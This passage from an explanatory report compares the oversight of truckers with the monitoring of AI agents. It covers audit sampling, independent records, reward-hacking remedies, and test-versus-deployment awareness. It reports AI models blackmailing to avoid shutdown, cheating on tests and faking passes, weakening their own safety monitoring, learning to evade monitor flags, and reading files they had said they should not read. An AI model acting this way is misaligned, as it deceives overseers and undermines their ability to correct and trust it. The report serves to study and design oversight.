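| Similar dilemmas in which an AI behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas in which it also discusses its ethical reasons | About 30 million | About 3% |
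| A larger set of the same kind | About 85 million | About 1% |
| Conversations advising a user who faces an ethical dilemma | 3 million | About 1% |

Training on responses that only showed good behavior worked surprisingly poorly. Responses that also discussed the reasons for it worked much better, even though the AI made the right choice in both sets.

The advice conversations matched the best result with about 1/28 as much material. They also resembled the test much less, because the user faced the dilemma and the AI had no tools to act with. The quality of the conversations mattered a great deal. For the final version, Claude rewrote each response to fit Anthropic's constitution, the company's document on how it wants Claude to behave. Without this step, the misbehavior rate was 19 percent.

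Kutasov and colleagues also used automated audits, which cover a wider range of misbehavior than the test. Training on dilemmas like those in the test did not reduce misbehavior in the audits. The model trained on advice did best in the audits' overall category for misaligned behavior. Anthropic's released models showed a similar pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on the artificial dilemmas, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on those dilemmas.

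Training on test-like cases can therefore remove the warning that the test used to give while leaving most of the problem in place. An overseer can still train on such cases, but needs to keep other tests out of training to find out whether the improvement is real.

Some training material improved behavior even on tests that looked nothing like it. When the researchers trained a model on documents about the constitution and fictional stories about AIs behaving well, its blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 percent, although the stories weren't about blackmail. In further experiments, the benefits of the constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

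Models that chose blackmail in these tests often wrote that a shutdown would prevent them from achieving their goal, which sometimes read like a motive. The researchers think the main cause was a gap in Claude's safety training, which had consisted mostly of ordinary chats without tools. In an unfamiliar situation, the model may have treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and continued it as science fiction would. This idea is consistent with the model misbehaving more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. It is also consistent with the success of the stories, though they may have worked by giving the model more examples of good conduct.

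Kutasov and colleagues do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to hack rewards in training that encourages it. They write that preventing this also requires developers to make sure the rewards are consistent with the constitution.

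## Which lessons carry over from drivers to AI agents

Neither a trucking carrier nor a company using an AI agent can watch all of the work it assigns, so both rely on records and scores that leave things out. The trucking cases suggest six lessons for overseers, some with much better support than others.

| Proposed lesson | Trucking evidence | Does it hold for AI agents? |
|---|---|---|
| Track what the monitor does not measure | Moderate | Carries over |
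| Do not let a monitor grade its own effect | Moderate | Carries over |
| Keep the monitor's supplier independent of the monitored party | Strong on the danger, weak on the cure | Partly |
| Check records against evidence that party does not control | Good | Carries over |
| Relieve the pressure that makes cheating pay | Weak | Partly |
| Allow a legitimate way to stop or object | Very weak | Not shown by trucking, though AI experiments support it |

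### Contracts, agents and insiders

Economists call this a principal-agent problem. A principal delegates work to an agent who knows more about the work and may want something different. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares their contract with a reward function, the rule that scores an AI system's actions in training. Neither can cover every situation. Suppose a mover is paid for each box carried across a room, and a vase stands in the way. The contract doesn't mention the vase, but the mover walks around it, because breaking it could mean paying for it, losing the job or feeling ashamed. A robot that earns points only for boxes ignores the vase. Law and custom fill the gaps in the mover's contract, and Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think AI systems will need something similar.

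Today's AI agents have learned a great deal about law and custom from their training text and would probably avoid breaking the vase, but this knowledge has not made them reliably honest. *CheatBench* (2026), a test of cheating by AI agents, describes a case in which Claude Opus 5 opened a colleague's designs immediately after writing that it should not read them. Custom can also fill gaps with bad practices. The dispatcher who told a driver to drive the last four miles at a speed below the recorder's threshold was drawing on custom, and Vaid's agents cheated far more often after they had seen an accepted cheat.

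In *Governing AI Agents* (2025), law professor Kolt doubts that the usual remedies for principal-agent problems will work on AI. Rewards and penalties depend on the agent caring about money or freedom. People can't keep up with agents that work at superhuman speed, and AI monitors can fail in the same ways as the agents they watch. Kolt adds that the problem with AI agents is often a lack of competence rather than motivation. This objection is weaker now that agents can understand a programming task well enough to fake a passing result despite explicit instructions not to.

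*Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) argues that scheming is a rational response to imperfect monitoring if an agent has a goal that conflicts with its overseer's, has private information, and knows it is being overseen. Truckers who falsify logs meet all three conditions. But it is hard to establish that AI agents have a conflicting goal, and Vaid's agents put their cheats in code that anyone could read.

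Microsoft's chief executive has proposed a more practical comparison. Nadella (2026), in *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era*, advises companies to treat AI models as insider risks, like employees with access to important systems. He does not assume that models are malicious, only that any capable insider can make mistakes or fall under someone else's control. Companies have managed that risk for decades by verifying identities, limiting access and logging activity. (Anthropic had already likened models to insider threats, in a text that *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) reproduces, but that text described models that intentionally choose harmful actions.)

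Controls on human insiders work partly because employees fear losing their jobs or going to prison. Kolt's objection applies to that deterrent, but not to limits on access, which work without fear. Nadella also sets aside "the hard problem of alignment", so his proposal is about containing a model that might do harm rather than aligning it. Microsoft has a commercial interest in the idea. Nine days after Nadella's essay, *Microsoft targets the 'agentic insider' with new controls for rogue AI agents* (Riley, 2026) reported on the company's own products for this purpose.

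Insider controls may also fail when the company doesn't want to catch the insider. In some of the trucking log-fraud cases, drivers said their carriers had arranged the false records to get loads delivered. A company that deploys AI agents might similarly care more about finished tasks than honest reports, and its own controls would then not protect anyone outside the company.

### What the monitor leaves out

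After the ELD mandate, small carriers' hours violations fell while their citations for unsafe driving rose. This is moderate evidence that one kind of violation replaced the other, since nobody followed individual drivers. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield use Holmström and Milgrom's multitask model to draw a similar conclusion about AI. In their example, a self-driving car's designers can easily reward it for arriving quickly without speeding or crashing, but it is hard to score how well the car makes room for other drivers. A strong reward for speed could make the car less cooperative, so a weaker one may work better overall.

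For AI agents, as for drivers, effort on the measured task can help or hurt the rest of the work, and an overseer has to measure the rest to find out which. In experiments at Anthropic, training on test-like dilemmas improved the test results but not the results of wider audits, while training on advice conversations improved both.

An overseer also needs to check the monitor against a separate measure of the behavior that matters. In the small waySmart trial and in Google's training run, the monitor's count improved a lot while that behavior barely changed or got worse.

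AI developers can test a monitor more directly than carriers usually can. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) describes a proposal by Chan and colleagues called oversight red-teaming. A company directs an AI system to subvert the company's research, for instance by sabotaging experiments, and checks whether its normal oversight catches the system. Because the company knows how many violations it planted, it can calculate the share that the monitor missed. The test may underestimate how much the monitor would miss in practice, since an agent that misbehaves on request might do so more obviously than one that misbehaves unprompted.

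Test conditions can also make an agent look better behaved than it is. *CheatBench* found that adding "Don't cheat!" or a reminder to submit one's own work could substantially reduce cheating, though the reminder made Gemini 3.8 Flash cheat more. A low cheating rate on a test that includes such a warning is weak evidence about ordinary work, where users often leave it out.

### Who supplies the monitor

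The log-editing cases are strong evidence that letting sellers certify their own devices is dangerous when their customers are the carriers being monitored. We have much less evidence that independent testing prevents this, because nobody has compared the share of false logs under different certification systems.

The company that runs an AI agent, not the agent itself, buys the monitor and can shop around for a lenient one. Often one developer supplies both the agent and the monitor. The trucking lesson therefore applies to companies with little change. Bodkin and colleagues propose embedding outside auditors in AI companies for long enough to understand the work, replacing them periodically, and barring anyone from auditing work they helped to produce.

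A monitor from an independent supplier can still share the agent's faults. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) warns that using AI to verify AI creates false confidence when both have the same blind spots. *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* (2026) compares AI reasoning with Romanian lawmakers' own explanations of their bills. It uses one model to judge another because AI judges tend to favor their own output, but cautions that the judge may miss the most widespread errors if all commercial models learn from similar data. Nadella also opposes letting a model verify its own work, and calls one opaque model watching another "nested black boxes".

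The lesson therefore carries over only in part. A separate supplier reduces the conflict of interest, but the overseer also has to check whether the monitor and the agent make the same mistakes. Trucking had a similar problem when carriers could replace a revoked ELD with the same software sold under another brand.

### Evidence the agent cannot edit

Inspectors have caught fabricated logs by comparing them with documents such as fuel receipts, which neither the driver nor the carrier writes. This is good evidence that outside records expose fraud, though nobody knows how many false logs the inspectors missed.

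*Truthgate* (2026) applies the same idea to AI agents that write code. The agent works in a sandbox, a sealed-off environment where it may read, change and run anything. In one experiment, that includes the transcript of its own work. The host computer, which the agent can't reach, reruns the tests and compares the files. In most experiments, it also counts network traffic and keeps a signed log of every tool the agent uses. If the agent reports that it passed a test, the overseer can check that claim against the host's record.

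This lesson carries over most directly, because any person or agent that controls a record can falsify it. Nadella asks for much the same when he writes that every meaningful action should leave "tamper-proof human readable evidence". OpenAI has disclosed that agents weakened their own safety monitoring, which is a practical reason to keep that evidence out of an agent's reach.

An outside record may not expose cheating if the test itself is faulty, because rerunning the test will only confirm that the cheating program passes. *Truthgate* makes the task impossible to do honestly in most of its experiments, so the researchers know that any pass is a cheat. In ordinary work, someone has to notice that the test is wrong.

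### How many tasks to audit

Suppose that an agent completes 1,000 tasks and falsifies 1 percent of the results, or about 10. The company picks *n* tasks at random to audit, and its check recognizes a false result with probability *d*. If each task is equally likely to be false, independently of the others, the chance of catching at least one is

1 − (1 − 0.01*d*)*ⁿ*

| Tasks audited | Check recognizes half of false results | Check recognizes all false results |
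|---|---|---|
| 20 (2%) | 10% | 18% |
| 100 (10%) | 39% | 63% |

Even the best audit in the table finds only about one of the 10 false results on average. That is far too few if each false result could cause serious harm. But if the company mainly wants to know whether its agent ever falsifies results, finding one is enough, and the company can then examine the rest of the agent's work.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) uses a similar formula for auditors who inspect a company's data controls. If they inspect 8 of 20 controls and recognize 80 percent of the faults they look at, they have a 32 percent chance of finding a given fault in one audit and a 69 percent chance over three yearly audits. The paper recommends better checks or better targeting instead of more auditors. In the formula, doubling the number of inspections helps as much as doubling the reliability of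 each check, so this advice depends on better checks costing less than more inspections.

Both calculations assume that each check succeeds or fails independently of the others. Suppose instead that the check catches half of false results because it can detect one kind of falsification but never another. If the agent uses only the second kind, auditing all 1,000 tasks will catch nothing. A blind spot shared by the agent and its monitor is therefore worse than random errors by the monitor.

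Random audits are also inefficient when failures are rare. Bodkin and colleagues calculate that 22 audits give a 90 percent chance of finding at least one failure if 10 percent of the work would fail. At a failure rate of 1 percent, the same formula requires about 230. They recommend using warning signs to choose what to audit, and also auditing some work at random to track trends. Roadcheck shows why the random audits are needed, because its tampering orders can't be used to estimate how common false logs are.

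Auditors also need a reason to keep looking. Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, model an AI "solver" that can gain by misbehaving and an AI "auditor" that pays a cost for each check. If neither can do better by changing its behavior alone, the two rates are

audit rate = gain from misbehaving ÷ gap between the solver's reward and its penalty

honest share = (reward for a catch − cost of an audit) ÷ (reward for a catch + penalty for a false alarm)

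Suppose misbehaving gains the solver 1 point and the gap is 4 points. The auditor then checks a quarter of the answers. If the auditor gains 10 points for each catch, loses 1 point for each audit and loses nothing for false alarms, 90 percent of the answers are honest. If a heavier penalty doubles the gap to 8 points, the audit rate halves to an eighth, but the honest share stays at 90 percent because it depends only on the auditor's rewards.

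Truck inspectors may have responded similarly when they expected electronic logs to be clean and checked them only briefly. But the balance in the model is unstable, so real systems need not settle there. Agarwal and colleagues instead kept adjusting the rewards of both AI systems during training. In experiments with a small open model, this reduced hallucinations (plausible but wrong answers) on programming tasks by up to 52 percent.

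### Pressure and a way out

Levy's view that pay by the mile and tight schedules lead drivers to cheat is plausible but largely untested. An AI agent isn't paid by the mile, but a faulty test that no correct program can pass can put it in much the same position as a driver given a delivery appointment that no one could keep legally.

*ImpossibleBench* (2025) gave agents programming tasks of this kind. Letting them try again after a failed submission raised the average cheating rate from 33 to 38 percent on one set of impossible tasks. On the ordinary versions, it also raised the completion rate from 80 to 83 percent. Repeated failure seems to add some pressure to cheat, but the effect is small and the extra attempts are useful. The lesson carries over in part, because companies can repair impossible tasks and stop rewarding passes that agents get by cheating, but they have no equivalent of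 raising a driver's pay.

Drivers may lawfully refuse an unsafe trip, and many in FMCSA's survey did. Nobody has tested whether a safer way to refuse would reduce false logs, so trucking offers little support for this lesson. The AI experiments are more encouraging. *ImpossibleBench* let agents flag a task for a human and stop, which cut cheating from 54 to 9 percent for GPT-5 and from 49 to 12 percent for OpenAI's o3. It helped Claude Opus 4.1 much less. *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (2026) reports that just telling GPT-5 to stop and report conflicting tests had reduced its cheating on such tasks from 66 to 54 percent.

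It also describes an experiment by Gomez on eight models:

| Remedy | Rate of reward hacking |
|---|---|
| None | 23.6% |
| A simple instruction not to hack | 16.9% |
| A structured way to report problems | 15.0% |
| A written policy against hacking | 9.7% |
| The policy and the reporting channel | 5.3% |

Gomez detected no loss in completed tasks, and the reports also helped identify defective tasks. With both remedies, no agent that reported a problem also hacked.

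Letting agents stop and explain a problem does not always prevent cheating. Vaid's agents also had this option, yet nearly all of the Luna agents cheated after seeing one cheat accepted. Results for 2025 models may not hold for newer ones. On matched tasks in *CheatBench*, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro cheated less than several 2026 models. Overall cheating rates in the benchmark ranged from 11.2 percent for Claude Opus 5.5 to 77.9 percent for Grok 4.7.

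Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that an AI system's willingness to seek human input could be a sign of good alignment, because leaving a decision to a human is worse for a system whose goals differ from the human's. But a strategic system could ask only when it expects the answer to suit its goals. Overseers would have to look at what an agent asks about and what it does without asking, as well as how often it asks.

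### Retraining and copies

A manager can coach or fire a driver, while a developer can retrain the model behind every copy of an agent. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield point out that people bring their own interests to a job, whereas designers set an AI system's goal. In principle, that removes the conflict of interest, but training rewards whatever scores well, which may not be what the designers wanted.

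Retraining also makes monitoring riskier. Each driver has to learn separately how to brake gently enough not to trigger a camera. But if a monitor's findings count toward an AI model's training score, the model can learn to avoid being flagged, as apparently happened in Google's run, and every copy of the model would share what it learned. A developer therefore needs at least one good monitor whose findings never influence training.

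Developers can also hide from an AI agent whether a task is a test or has real consequences. *Imperfect Recall and AI delegation* models an agent that cannot tell which it is facing. A badly aligned agent may then reveal itself during a test, or behave well during real work in case it is a test. Truckers, by contrast, know when they are at a weigh station, and CVSA announces its Roadcheck campaign in advance. Developers keep this advantage only while the agent can't tell tests from real work.

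Copies of one model share its faults. In this respect, AI agents are more like truckers' electronic recorders than like the drivers, because more than a hundred brands of recorder can share parts of the same software. A false result from one agent is therefore reason to suspect every copy, and a fault that the monitor misses may be present in thousands of them. But copies behave alike only in similar circumstances. In Vaid's experiments, whether an agent cheated could depend on what it had just read, so an audit has to cover different situations as well as many copies.

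### More records than readers

A company can log nearly every action an AI agent takes, far more than an ELD records about a driver. Kolt counts this as an advantage of AI agents over human ones. Kolt also mentions that researchers have built deceptive AI systems to test safeguards, an experiment they could not run on people.

The harder problem is finding people to read the records. Bodkin and colleagues quote the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". They propose auditing the people responsible for AI-written work. In a meeting of perhaps 90 minutes, those people would have to explain how the work functions, with no AI answering for them. If they failed, the company would have to pause any release that depended on the work until they could show they understood it.

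This would again mean monitoring human workers. Bodkin and colleagues propose letting staff appeal and barring companies from using a failed audit in discipline or performance reviews. The UPS contract similarly bars the company from using sensor alerts to discipline drivers. Without such protection, engineers would have a reason to rehearse answers or hide what they don't understand.

### Wages, fatigue and privacy

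AI agents do not get tired, so the safety reason for limiting truckers' hours does not apply to them. They also earn no wages and have no reason to fear a fine or a 10-hour stop. Kolt warns that giving an AI agent its own money to protect could create a conflict of interest with the people it works for. Still, *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) reviews experiments in which language models responded to contracts and to how visible their actions were. Models can respond this way without wanting money. Agarwal and colleagues, for example, say a model has an "incentive" only when training makes a behavior more likely.

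Financial penalties therefore have to fall on the companies involved. Kolt suggests basing liability on who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to repair it. If liability depended only on how closely a company controlled its agent, companies could reduce their liability by controlling it less. They could also dispute who had control, as in the Extra Mile case, where a carrier told the court that its device seller controlled the records.

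Drivers can also quit, which costs the carrier money and may lead it to realize that its monitoring has gone too far. An AI agent keeps working even if its monitor is bad, so the company has to look for the problem itself.

Some resistance by drivers is justified. Long-haul truckers live in their cabs, so refusing to be filmed there is different from faking a log. There is no good evidence that AI agents have a comparable interest in privacy, so privacy doesn't excuse an agent that switches off its monitor. But the logs of its work can contain other people's emails, files and medical records. Those people's claim to privacy limits who should be able to read the logs and how long a company should keep them.
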